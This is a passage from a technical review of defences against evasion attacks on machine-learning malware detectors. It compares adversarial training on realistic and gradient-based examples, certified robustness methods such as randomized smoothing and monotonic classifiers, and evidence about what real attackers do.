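Here $D$ is the training data and $S(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may use. Image researchers define $S(x)$ as everything within a norm budget. For malware, it should contain the altered programs that still work. A defender who trains with a norm budget is therefore preparing for a different set of inputs from the one attackers use.

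Defenders still have a practical reason to train against small perturbations, because these examples are much faster to generate than working malware. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) measured how long different attacks take to produce one example. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns within the perturbation budget whenever a step exceeds it, took 0.002 seconds for a malware feature vector. AIMED, which alters actual Windows programs and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still work, took 45.3 seconds. At those rates, 1,500 examples take 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED.

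Dyrmishi and colleagues then tested whether training a detector on adversarial examples that are easy to generate protects it against ones that are hard to generate. They used 17,584 Windows programs, half of them malicious, and described each with 24,222 static features. Their detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They altered 1,500 pieces of malware with each of four attacks, added the results to the training data with the label "malicious", and retrained the detector.

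Two of the attacks were versions of MoEvA2, which searches for evasive feature vectors without using gradients. Only one version enforced rules that the team had derived from the Windows file format and example files. For instance, a vector cannot list more individual imported functions than the total it gives. The team then measured how much of the malware altered by AIMED each detector still caught.

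| Examples added in retraining | Share that obeyed the feature rules | Accuracy on unaltered files | Accuracy on malware altered by AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

Training on PGD examples improved accuracy by 0.58 percentage points, or roughly six files in a test of about 1,069. Neither this gain nor the small losses with MoEvA2 mean much. Training on AIMED examples cut the share of altered malware that got through from 23.75% to 4.76%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered files.

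Every vector from the rule-bound version of MoEvA2 satisfied the rules, but training on these vectors worked no better than training on vectors that broke the rules. Some of the rule-abiding vectors may still not have matched any possible program, and even a vector that does is of little use in training if it is unlike the ones attackers produce. This version was also not much faster than the realistic attack, taking 36 seconds per example.

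When Dyrmishi and colleagues increased the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000, accuracy against AIMED stayed flat. They conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement on a small scale, they never will, however much computing power is used. A fourfold increase is limited evidence for so general a claim, but the results give no reason to expect that a larger increase would help.

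The way the team applied PGD could explain the result. A random forest has no useful gradient, so the team generated the PGD examples against a neural network trained on the same data. Some of these examples may not have fooled the forest, and training on them would then have done little to make it more robust. This explanation is less convincing for MoEvA2, which needs no gradient and for which the paper mentions no substitute model. The team also generated each set of examples only once, whereas standard adversarial training keeps generating new ones as the model changes.

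### Direction and distance

To explain the result, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the attacks move a file in feature space. They measured direction with cosine similarity. For two perturbations $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ it is

$$\frac{\delta_a \cdot \delta_b}{\lVert \delta_a \rVert \, \lVert \delta_b \rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The perturbations from PGD and from both versions of MoEvA2 had an average similarity of 0.39 to those from AIMED. That corresponds to an angle of about 67 degrees.

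The attacks differed far more in how far they moved the file. The team defined an attack's "aggressiveness" as the distance between the original and altered files, divided by the distance from the original to the nearest harmless file that the detector correctly labels. A value of 1 means that the altered file is as far from the original as that harmless file is. PGD averaged 0.02 and AIMED averaged 42.26.

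The gradient attack found errors very close to the original malware, and training on them corrected the model only in that neighbourhood. AIMED's files lay far outside it. Their average distance of 42.26 is probably larger than the typical distance, because the paper reports a standard deviation of 629.34 that appears to belong to AIMED. If so, a few extreme files pull the average up. Even so, a perturbation budget chosen to match the PGD examples would exclude most of AIMED's files.

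A larger budget would not have solved the problem. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested several, and raising the L2 budget above 0.1 did not move the PGD examples any further from the originals. The budget only sets a maximum, and an attack that causes an error with a small change does not need a larger one.

### Botnets and text

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the same comparison on two other tasks, and unrealistic training did better on both. One task was detecting the network traffic of botnets, which are groups of infected computers that an attacker controls. The other was classifying short texts, including film reviews and offensive tweets. The table shows results for one dataset from each task. "Accuracy" is the share of realistic adversarial examples that the model still classified correctly.

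| | Windows malware | Botnet traffic (Neris) | Offensive tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no adversarial training | 76.25% | 0% | 11.56% |
| Accuracy after unrealistic training | 76.83% | 100% | 19.20% |
| Accuracy after realistic training | 95.24% | 100% | 43.21% |
| Similarity of direction | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Aggressiveness, unrealistic attack | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Aggressiveness, realistic attack | 42.26 | 0.49 | 0.80 |

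On botnet traffic, PGD training protected the model completely against FENCE, a realistic attack that changes features while keeping them consistent with each other. For instance, the total number of bytes has to match the number of packets. None of the PGD examples obeyed such rules, but both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, so a model that learned to resist one also resisted the other. PGD training worked just as well on two other botnets.

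The botnet experiment is weaker evidence for training on unrealistic examples than it seems. FENCE is designed so that its vectors can be turned back into traffic, but it works in feature space, and Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack on botnet detectors that alters the traffic itself. FENCE and the attack used in training also both used gradients and had the same L2 budget. The experiment therefore shows that training against one bounded attack on features can protect against another. That is a much easier test than the one for malware.

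One of the other two botnet detectors was also poor to begin with. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random botnet example higher than a random normal one, was 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Perfect accuracy on altered botnet traffic is little evidence that a detector works if it can barely distinguish botnet traffic from normal traffic.

In the text experiment, the unrealistic attack swapped characters inside words and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. A proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of the successful character swaps but only 7.31% of the synonym attacks. Training on character swaps gave some protection on all three text datasets, though always less than training on synonyms. Extending training from five rounds to 20 did not eliminate this difference.

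Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that training on unrealistic examples helps when they resemble realistic ones in direction, distance and the features they change. The malware and botnet results fit this explanation, but the text results fit it less well. The two text attacks were about as similar in direction as the two botnet attacks, and more similar in distance, yet training on the unrealistic examples helped only partly. To account for this, they add that the synonym attacks were spread more widely through the model's internal representation of the texts, so the character swaps left much of that space uncovered.

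That explanation may be right, but the team worked it out after seeing the results, and three tasks are too few to test it. The tasks also differed in model type, retraining method and what "realistic" meant. The malware result doesn't depend on the explanation, and it agrees with what Li, Akil and Bertino found about norm-bounded training.

### Broader training in feature space

The *PAD* paper on Android detectors is more favourable to training on feature vectors. Li and colleagues report that their detector stayed at least 83.45% accurate under 27 attacks on one dataset and at least 81.18% accurate under 30 attacks on another. On unaltered apps, its accuracy fell by less than 2.16%. They also report that it matched or outperformed many VirusTotal scanners on realistic altered malware.

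However, *PAD* does not rely on a small norm budget. Its training combines several kinds of attack, and the model learns from data to recognize altered vectors that look unlike ordinary software. The variety of the training examples, rather than whether they correspond to actual programs, may therefore explain why this result differs from that of Dyrmishi and colleagues.

*PAD*'s main weakness supports that reading. The accuracy figures exclude an attack that imitates several harmless apps and keeps whichever version evades detection. *PAD* did not protect against this attack when the attacker had 10 harmless apps to imitate on one dataset, or 30 on the other. An attacker who imitates other software has no reason to stay close to the original malware.

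### Results from small datasets

All of these percentages depend on the detector's training data. In *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) trained the same neural network, which reads a file's raw bytes, on three datasets and tested each version. The smallest dataset, with 8,598 files, resembled the one in an earlier study whose results they wanted to check. The largest had 12.5 million training files and was meant to match the scale of a commercial product.

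They ran the same attacks on each version, using 400 pieces of malware that version had correctly detected. The table shows the success rates of two attacks at the largest change they tested.

| Files used for training | Copying content from harmless files | One-step gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8,598 (whole dataset) | 9% | 1% |
| About 900,000 | 2% | 33% |
| 12.5 million | 1% | 71% |

A researcher with only the smallest dataset would have concluded that copying worked better than the gradient attack and that neither was very dangerous. But on the largest dataset, the gradient attack succeeded 71 times as often as copying. Suciu and colleagues think the small model had overfitted, meaning it had learned peculiarities of its few training files. They suggest that a model trained on more data learns more about the order of bytes in a file, which makes a single gradient calculation more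 useful to an attacker.

Suciu and colleagues could not reproduce some of the earlier study's results, even on the small dataset. That study had reported success rates of up to 15% for random additions, but they found 0% on all three datasets. Their version of the study's main gradient attack also failed every time, although they had handled one detail of the network's input differently.

The largest model also classified unaltered files much more accurately than the smallest, at 89% against 73%, so high accuracy on ordinary files did not protect it against the gradient attack. At most two of the 400 adversarial files in each experiment fooled both of the larger models, whereas researchers had found that adversarial images did transfer between models.

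These experiments did not include adversarial training, so they cannot show whether the result of Dyrmishi and colleagues would change with more data. But that result came from about 12,300 training files, which is closer to the smallest dataset here than to the other two. PGD training might fail more or less severely on a commercial detector, and the 76.83% and 95.24% figures might not hold there.

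### Training on realistic changes

Other teams have since trained detectors on realistic changes, including the team that ran the Android experiment, which added adversarial training to the extended version of its paper. The main obstacle is the amount of computation this training takes. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) reduced it by editing reports of what a program does instead of the program itself. They targeted a machine-learning component that classifies a sandbox's text reports in a widely used commercial antivirus product.

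They used reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agent edits a malware report one entry at a time and earns a reward if the detector labels the result benign. They then add the edited reports to the training data with the label "malicious" and train the detector on them. The agent attacks the new version, and the cycle runs 15 times.

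The agent may make only changes that the team believes an attacker could reproduce in a working program. It can add entries to a report and replace most kinds of entry, but it can't remove any. If it changes a file's name, it has to change that name throughout the report. These rules don't keep the changes small, because the agent may make 1,000 or 2,000 of them and the average report has only about 1,000 entries.

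With a limit of 1,000 changes, the attack succeeded against 73.8% of malware reports before any adversarial training. Training on gradient-based examples reduced this to 72.2%. Training on the agent's examples reduced it to 0%, or to 1.6% when the limit was 2,000 changes. Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99% throughout.

The gradient result is close to what Dyrmishi and colleagues found, even though one detector analyses files and the other analyses records of behaviour. In both studies, training on gradient-based examples improved protection by less than two percentage points at the standard setting, while training on realistic examples stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded. Both teams ran the comparison to make a case for realistic training, so a test by someone trying to get the most out of gradient-based training would be valuable.

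A full training run took about 45 hours. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate that building and running a new program after every change would have increased this to seven years on average, because each sandbox run lasts 150 seconds. They see this as an advantage for defenders, who only need the report that a working program would generate, while an attacker has to produce the program itself.

The shortcut works only if the edited reports match what real programs would do. The team checked this by hand on a few examples and showed that the changes were technically possible, but it did not build the thousands of programs that the reports describe. Its dataset of 26,200 programs included malware from only three families, and every program ran without a network connection, so the original reports may have missed some behaviour.

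### One round or many

A detector that has learned to resist one batch of altered malware may still be vulnerable to the next. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares a single round of retraining with repeated rounds. In its version of the formula above, $S(x)$ contains changes that preserve a program's function, with no norm budget. The attack tool, MAB-malware, alters actual Windows files and learns which changes work.

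In the single-round version, the tool attacks the original detector once, and the defender retrains on the files that evaded it. In the repeated version, the tool attacks each new detector, and the defender retrains on the successful files from all rounds so far. At the end, the tool attacks the finished detector with malware it has not altered before. The table shows the share of files that evaded detection in this final test.

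| Malware family | No retraining | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round of training was nearly enough for Mokes but almost useless for DCRat. With DCRat, the tool produced 155 new evasive files in each of three rounds before the detector learned to stop it. Realistic examples can therefore fail for a similar reason to unrealistic ones, because they cover only some of the changes an attacker can make and the attacker then uses others that the detector has not seen.

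The figures for repeated rounds come from very few files. Jurečková and colleagues used 500 samples per family, half of them harmless, to keep the computation manageable. The percentages in the table fit test sets of 48, 53 and 50 pieces of malware, so the 1.89% for Strab would be a single file. They also report that repeated training raised the average number of queries for a successful attack on Strab from about 31 to 3,118, but the higher figure would then come from one success. Even if 0 out of 50 files evaded detection, the true evasion rate could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

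The team chose these three families because the tool had worked well on them before, which makes the improvement easier to see but less representative of malware in general. The team did not measure whether the altered files still worked. If many were broken, the detector may partly have learned to recognise damage that a careful attacker would avoid.

### Attacks that were not in the training data

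A defender cannot choose an attacker's method, so the most useful way to test training on realistic attacks is with a different realistic attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran such a test only for text. On offensive tweets, training on one attack raised accuracy against another from 18.45% to 44.95%, about as high as against the attack used in training. However, the two attacks were fairly similar, since both replaced words with synonyms.

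Their malware experiment used AIMED for both training and testing, so the 95.24% may partly reflect traces that AIMED leaves in the files it alters and that another tool would not. Jurečková and colleagues also used one tool throughout. Their repeated rounds show that the detector can withstand new attempts by that tool, but not how it would do against a different one.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues went a little further by training a new agent from scratch for the final test, which guards against a detector that has learned only one agent's behavior. But the new agent had the same list of permitted changes, and the team's theoretical guarantee covers only an attacker who is limited to that list and uses it optimally.

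They also warn that adversarial training against one kind of change can make a model more vulnerable to others. They therefore recommend training on every change a real attacker could make, and possibly on no others. That requires a complete list, but theirs leaves out removing behaviour from a program, because that would mean rewriting the source code. Their threat model includes malware writers, who have the source code.

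## Detectors designed around what an attacker can change

Adversarial training protects a detector mainly against changes like those in its training data. Some researchers instead identify the kinds of change an attacker can make, then design a detector whose verdict no combination of those changes can reverse. A perturbation budget limits the size of a change, whereas this approach limits only the kinds of change allowed. An attacker who can add content but not remove it, for example, may add any amount.

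### What a certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change from a stated set can alter the model's decision on a given input. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, write it as

$$f(x) = f(x') \quad \text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{N}(x),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(x)$ is the set of altered inputs that the certificate covers. When an attack fails, a defender learns only that one method failed. A certificate rules out every method, including those nobody has invented yet, as long as the altered input stays inside $\mathcal{N}(x)$. Its value therefore depends on how well that set matches what attackers can do.

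For images, $\mathcal{N}(x)$ is usually a ball, the set of all inputs within some norm distance of $x$. A ball around a malware file includes broken files and leaves out working ones. Leaving out working files weakens a certificate, but Huang and colleagues point out that including broken ones only makes the guarantee stronger than it needs to be.

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, give a norm-based certificate for a detector with 2,381 features. They use randomised smoothing, in which the defender makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large, a small change to the input cannot overturn it. In their worked example, the model classifies 90 of 100 copies as malicious. Allowing for chance, they estimate that it would classify at least 78% of all possible copies as malicious,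 which a formula converts into an L2 radius of about 0.23.

That radius is very small for file features. Flipping a yes-or-no feature or adding one item to a count moves the vector by 1. Unless the defender rescales the features, which the paper does not mention, the certificate doesn't cover even one such change.

The guarantee may not hold inside the radius either. The formula comes from work on images, where the noise affects every input number. Giri and colleagues blank out a fifth of the feature groups and add noise to a tenth of the features in the rest, so a given feature is unaltered in about 72% of the copies. If the model were very sensitive to one feature, a tiny change to that feature could switch most of the votes.

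In their test on rewritten malware, smoothing helped little, because the undefended model already caught 99.80% of the files and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. A clear gap appeared only when they also corrupted the feature vectors with random noise, which need not correspond to any change in a program.

### Monotonic classifiers

A linear detector with no negative weights is monotonic, meaning that raising a feature's value never lowers the malice score. In the seven-feature toy detector, features C, D, F and G each had a weight of −1, so the malware could evade detection by adding three of them. With those weights set to 0, the malware scores at least 3.5 whatever features its author adds.

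But the detector can no longer recognise harmless software that shares a feature with malware. A harmless program with A, D, F and G used to score 3 − 3 = 0. It now scores 3, above the threshold of 1, so the detector flags it. Raising the threshold to 3.2 would clear this program and still catch the original malware, but it would miss any malware that has A without B or E. In practice, a defender would apply the constraint during training so that the other weights could adjust, but there would still be no feature that could count in a program's favour.

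In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) used over a million programs from VirusTotal to measure how much detection drops with a monotonic classifier. Their classifier, which used only features selected for monotonic classification, detected 62% of malware while flagging 1% of harmless files. They report that this detection rate was about 13% lower than that of a regular classifier with unrestricted features. The regular classifier therefore caught about 75% of the malware if they mean percentage points, or about 71% if they mean a proportion of its detection rate.

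A false-positive rate of 1% is also fairly high. Huang and colleagues describe rates below 0.1% to 1% as typical targets, because false alarms annoy users. At 1%, a company that scans 100,000 harmless files each day would get 1,000 false alarms a day.

Chen and colleagues got better results on PDFs, where their monotonic classifiers averaged 99% accuracy and flagged under 2% of harmless documents. But the dataset was small, and an unconstrained neural network flagged only 0.07% of them.

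The guarantee covers additions only. Microsoft notes in its explanation of monotonic models that an attacker could still evade one by removing malicious features.

Monotonic models can also analyse a program's behaviour as it runs. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, each new line in a program's log can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious, but never lower it. Later activity, however harmless it looks, therefore cannot offset earlier evidence or reverse a detection.

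### Which programs an attacker can reach

Monotonicity protects a detector only if the attacker can't lower its features. Gimenez and colleagues make this condition precise. Let $M$ be the set of changes available to the attacker, and write $P \preceq_M P'$ if those changes can turn program $P$ into program $P'$. This relation is a preorder, which means that it has two properties:

- Every program is reachable from itself, because the attacker can do nothing.
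- If $P'$ is reachable from $P$, and $P''$ is reachable from $P'$, then $P''$ is reachable from $P$.

The second property allows the attacker to make any number of changes. A preorder also differs from a distance because it need not be symmetric. The distance from $P$ to $P'$ always equals the distance from $P'$ to $P$, but an attacker who can only add content can turn a small program into a larger one and not the reverse.

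Let $\varphi$ be the feature mapping, $f$ the malice score and $\tau$ the threshold. The detector is robust against $M$ if, for all programs with $P \preceq_M P'$,

$$f(\varphi(P)) \ge \tau \;\Longrightarrow\; f(\varphi(P')) \ge \tau.$$

A detector is robust if, whenever it flags a program, it also flags everything the attacker can turn that program into. A detector that flags everything or nothing meets this definition, so robustness means little unless the detector also separates malware from harmless software.

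Proposition 1 gives a way to build such a detector. If no change in $M$ can lower any feature, and the classifier is monotonic, then the detector is robust. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose that the detector flags $P$ and that the attacker can turn $P$ into $P'$.
2. No available change lowers a feature, so every feature of $P'$ is at least as high as the same feature of $P$.
3. The classifier is monotonic, so $P'$ scores at least as high as $P$, and the detector flags it too.

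The argument depends on the choice of features, but not on the size of the change. Gimenez and colleagues single out histograms as fragile. If 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes have a certain value and an attacker adds 1,000 bytes with other values, the count is still 100, but the share drops from 10% to 5%. An attacker who can only add content can therefore lower a share but not a count. The EMBER features include shares of this kind.

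Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features whose values are hard to lower without the malware's source code, such as the number of functions a program imports. Some of the other features are signs that an automated tool has altered the file.

Proposition 2 is the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitably processed features. If an accurate robust detector exists, then an equally accurate monotonic one does too, so monotonicity doesn't inherently reduce accuracy.

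The proposition is weaker than it sounds because it shows that suitable features exist whenever a robust detector does, but not how to find them. The processed feature can be the original detector's output. Any detector's output is a monotonic function of itself, and if the detector is robust, an attacker cannot change its verdict from "malicious" to "benign", so the verdict is already a feature of the required kind.

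### ERDALT and learned features

Choosing features by hand takes an expert who knows what attackers can do. ERDALT, a neural network that Gimenez and colleagues designed, instead learns its features from examples of attacks. Its first layer computes weighted sums of the original features, and the remaining layers are monotonic.

Suppose an attacker can replace calls to one system function, X, with calls to an equivalent function, Y. Each replacement lowers the count of X by 1 and raises the count of Y by 1. The count of X is therefore unsafe as a feature, but the sum of the two counts doesn't change, so a monotonic classifier can use it. Training penalizes any weighted sum that one of the example attacks would lower.

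Gimenez and colleagues prove that ERDALT is robust if the attacker's changes can alter the feature vector in only finitely many ways and the training examples include all of them. No single change can then lower any weighted sum, so no sequence of changes can either. In practice, nobody has a complete set of examples, and because of side-effect features, the same change can affect different programs' feature vectors differently. The researchers therefore describe ERDALT as empirically robust, meaning it resists the attacks they tried but has no certificate.

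They ran eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malware samples that the detector had caught. The table compares the share of samples the detector still caught under all eight attacks with its AUC on unaltered files, which measures how well it separates malware from harmless software.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Malware that no attack got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | EMBER | 96.2% | 81.0% |
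| Monotonic decision trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Monotonic decision trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | EMBER features that no example attack lowered | 95.2% | 100% |
| ERDALT | Weighted sums of EMBER features | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | Weighted sums of EMBER features | 85.5% | 100% |

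Of the detectors in the table that no attack evaded, only the monotonic trees with hand-chosen features have a proof to support the 100% figure, and they have by far the lowest AUC. For the others, 100% means that none of 200 files evaded detection, which is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 1.5%.

Monotonicity did not help when the features were easy to lower. On the EMBER features, similar decision trees without the constraint resisted attacks 75.0% of the time, slightly more often than the monotonic ones. Tests that removed parts of ERDALT also showed that monotonicity alone did not help. An ordinary neural network resisted 82.0% of the time. This fell to 71.5% with only the monotonic layers, and rose to 91.0% with only the first layer and 96.0% with both.

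In ERDALT's own test, an ordinary random forest trained without any feature that an example attack had lowered outperformed ERDALT, with a higher AUC and no evasions. Adversarial training was about as robust as ERDALT, with an AUC of up to 97.6%. All of these methods used the same 1,033 altered files for training. Those files appear to come from the same toolkit as the test attacks, so the comparison does not show which method would work best against an unfamiliar attack.

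### Reducing the cost of monotonicity

Some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable with a given set of features. If a harmless program has every feature of a piece of malware, any monotonic detector that flags the malware must also flag the harmless program. More detailed features make such overlaps rarer.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) takes this approach with Android apps. Detectors like DREBIN often use a fixed list of 10,000 features and ignore the rest. In the paper's data, such a list left out about 72% of the features in a typical app, including any that first appeared after training. The paper's detector, MalSets, reads every feature in an app. The overlap problem affected 32% of malware with the fixed list and 3% with all features.

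MalSets uses a general text model and a small neural network to turn each feature's name into a list of 200 numbers. For each position in the list, it keeps the highest number among the app's features. Adding a feature cannot lower any of these maxima. A final layer with no negative weights turns them into a score, so adding a feature cannot lower the score either. Only this last layer needs the constraint on its weights.

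Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The attackers could add up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps to each piece of malware, and the team calculated how this would change the malware's features without building the altered apps. No attack evaded MalSets or any other monotonic detector, as monotonicity guarantees. The strongest attack evaded a version of MalSets without the monotonic constraint 96.5% of the time.

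They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. On unaltered apps, MalSets scored 38.4%, against 48.1% for the unconstrained version, a relative loss of 20.2%. Three monotonic versions of existing detectors lost between 22.8% and 64.9%. MalSets outscored ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison, some only by a tiny margin.

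These scores are all low because the test is hard. Only about a tenth of the apps are malicious, and some appeared three years after the initial training data. MalSets narrows the gap between monotonic and ordinary detectors, but its score is still a fifth lower than the same design can reach without the monotonic constraint.

### Guarantees for edited files

Neural networks that read a file's raw bytes need another kind of certificate. Huang and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another. Unlike a norm, which can compare only vectors of the same length, edit distance can compare files of different lengths.

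RS-Del makes 1,000 copies of a file, deleting bytes at random from each, and classifies the file by a majority vote over the copies. In the main setting, it deletes each byte with a probability of 99.5%. The vote is still 96.5% accurate on unaltered files, compared with 98.9% for the undefended network.

A short argument shows how large the certificate can be. Suppose that an attacker overwrites $r$ bytes, and let $p$ be the probability of deleting any given byte. With probability $p^r$, all the altered bytes disappear from a copy, which is then identical to one made from the original file. If a share $\mu$ of the original's copies vote "malicious", the share for the altered file is therefore at least

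$$\mu - 1 + p^r.$$

Huang and colleagues prove the same bound for any mix of $r$ edits. The edits cannot change the verdict as long as the bound is at least ½. Even with a unanimous vote ($\mu = 1$), a deletion rate of 99.5% can certify the verdict against at most 138 byte edits. A rate of 99.9% raises the limit to 692, but accuracy on unaltered files falls to 83.7%.

The median certificate was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file. For 91% of the test files, the detector gave the correct label and had a certificate of at least 128 bytes. These certificates come from sampling, so each holds with 95% confidence. The team could raise the median for malware to 582 bytes by accepting smaller certificates for harmless files.

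For comparison, they measured the median edit distance of each of five published attacks. The medians ranged from 17 bytes to 2.1 MB, and only two were within 137 bytes. RS-Del's effect on larger changes was unpredictable. On one dataset it cut the success rate of the 2.1 MB attack from 99.2% to 54.1%, but on another the rate rose from 76.2% to 100%.

Small certificates still have some use. Huang and colleagues found that 83% of the matches from a set of hand-written detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. A certified detector might therefore withstand some changes that would defeat those rules.

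In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) say 128 bytes is too few because the best attacks usually change thousands. Their detector divides a file into equal-sized chunks, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote. It first pads the file's sections so that inserted content does not shift the chunks around it. The method uses no sampling, so its certificates hold with certainty.

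Suppose a file has 100 chunks of 512 bytes and 90 of them vote "malicious". An attacker who inserts new content can add "benign" votes but leaves nearly all the existing votes unchanged. The lead is 80 votes, so the verdict withstands an insertion of up to 79 chunks, or about 40,000 bytes. Overwriting is more damaging because each overwritten chunk can switch a vote from "malicious" to "benign", which cuts the lead by two. The limit is then 39 chunks, or about 20,000 bytes. Both limits allow one extra chunk for content that straddles a boundary.

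The table compares the certified sizes with those of the published attacks. The comparison is by size alone and uses a 250 KB file, which is roughly typical of the files Huang and colleagues tested.

| Guarantee | What it covers | Certified size | Published attacks of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Any edits to bytes | 137 bytes (median) | 17 and 58 bytes |
| Gibert and colleagues | Blocks of inserted content | 10% of the file for 92–95% of files, 50% for 81–87%, and 100% for none | Up to 34.7 KB |
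| Monotonic classifier | Changes that lower no feature | No limit | All, including 2.1 MB |

The chunk method can never certify a file against an insertion as large as the original, because the attacker could then contribute half the votes. For overwriting, certified accuracy reaches zero at half the file's size. The certificate also depends on the changes being concentrated. Each separate change may touch two chunks, so in the example above, 21 two-byte changes in different places would exceed the certificate, although they total only 42 bytes.

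*AdaptDel* (2025) continues the work on edit distance with a deletion rate that can vary between inputs, but it focuses on text rather than malware.

### Features the malware cannot do without

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malware's malicious function. An attacker therefore can't remove it. In the toy detector, A is conserved because the malware cannot run without it.

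In ordinary adversarial training on feature vectors, the attack can delete features that malware needs in order to work. Training on the resulting vectors teaches the model to rely less on those features, even though working malware must keep them. Tong and colleagues therefore kept these conserved features fixed during adversarial training and let the attack change the rest.

Researchers tested four detectors of malicious PDFs against an attack that altered actual documents and used a sandbox to check that they stayed malicious. Two detectors used a document's structure, and two used its content and metadata. Ordinary training on feature vectors protected the content-based detectors but not the structural ones. Training with the conserved features held fixed protected the structural detectors too.

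Standard statistical methods did not identify the conserved features, so the team developed an algorithm to find them. The difficulty makes sense, because statistics on ordinary files do not distinguish features that malware needs from features that are merely common in it.

Tong and colleagues then tried several other realistic attacks. Detectors trained on examples from one realistic attack were fragile against others, but those trained on feature vectors with the conserved features fixed held up well against all of them, including attacks that got around the conserved features. This complicates the results on Windows malware, where only realistic examples gave useful protection. Feature vectors may be good enough for training if the simulated attacker preserves the features that malware needs. However, this evidence is experimental and provides no formal guarantee of robustness.

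### When attackers gain a new kind of change

A guarantee for a stated set of changes holds only for those changes, and an attacker may be able to make others. Suppose an attacker rewrites the toy malware to work without A, using a component that the detector does not measure. The malware's score falls from 3.5 to 0.5, and it evades the monotonic detector. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal from their tests and describe removing malicious features from working malware as an open problem. They also note that monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoning.

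Nor does the guarantee cover malware that the detector misses without any alteration, which was 38% in the test by Incer and colleagues.

A proof can also fail because the detector does not meet its conditions. Gibert and colleagues note that non-negative weights do not protect a network that ends in softmax, a common final step that weighs a malicious score against a benign one. Added content can raise the benign score too. Herzog and colleagues found a similar problem when they constrained only the output layer of an existing network. The constraint cut F1 from 37.5% to 17.5%, and the strongest attack still succeeded every time.

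Every defence that relies on anticipating the attacker has this weakness, including adversarial training. With a stated set, though, defenders can see what their protection covers. When a new technique appears, they can check which features it lowers, drop or combine those features, and retrain with the proof intact for the rest. Gimenez and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on defenders updating the list as attackers' capabilities change. Each update may reduce accuracy, and defenders have no protection against a new technique until somebody notices it.

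A guarantee that covers a well-chosen set of changes is also harder to get around than one that covers changes up to a certain size. An attacker can exceed 137 bytes by making more of the same kind of change, perhaps with almost no extra effort, but needs a different kind of change to get past a guarantee that covers every addition. Gimenez and colleagues observe that off-the-shelf tools can automate many additions, whereas some removals require the malware's source code, which criminals who rent malware from its developers may not have. The guarantee could be a serious obstacle for those customers, but it is a weaker one for the developers, who have the source code and can rewrite the program.

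## What attackers do against deployed detectors

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. If criminals evade detectors in other ways, a defence against optimised adversarial examples may protect against something that rarely happens, whether the changes are small or large. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for cases outside the laboratory. The team included staff from Meta and the antivirus company Norton, and Fabio Pierazzi, who co-wrote the Android study in which every altered app evaded its detector.

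### The search for real cases

Apruzzese's team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. "Evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides for a February 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese said the team had found no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or used gradients. The database searches are a weak test, because a news story about malware that got past an antivirus product would probably use neither term.

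The team then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector. A phishing page imitates a genuine website to steal passwords or other information. The detector runs several image classifiers on a page, for instance to recognise logos and find login forms, and produces a confidence score. If the score is inconclusive, a human analyst examines the page.

In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of these pages looking for possible adversarial examples, and stopped when they had found 100, after about 4,600 pages. Most of the other pages they viewed were unlike anything in the training data, such as pages with a company's new logo.

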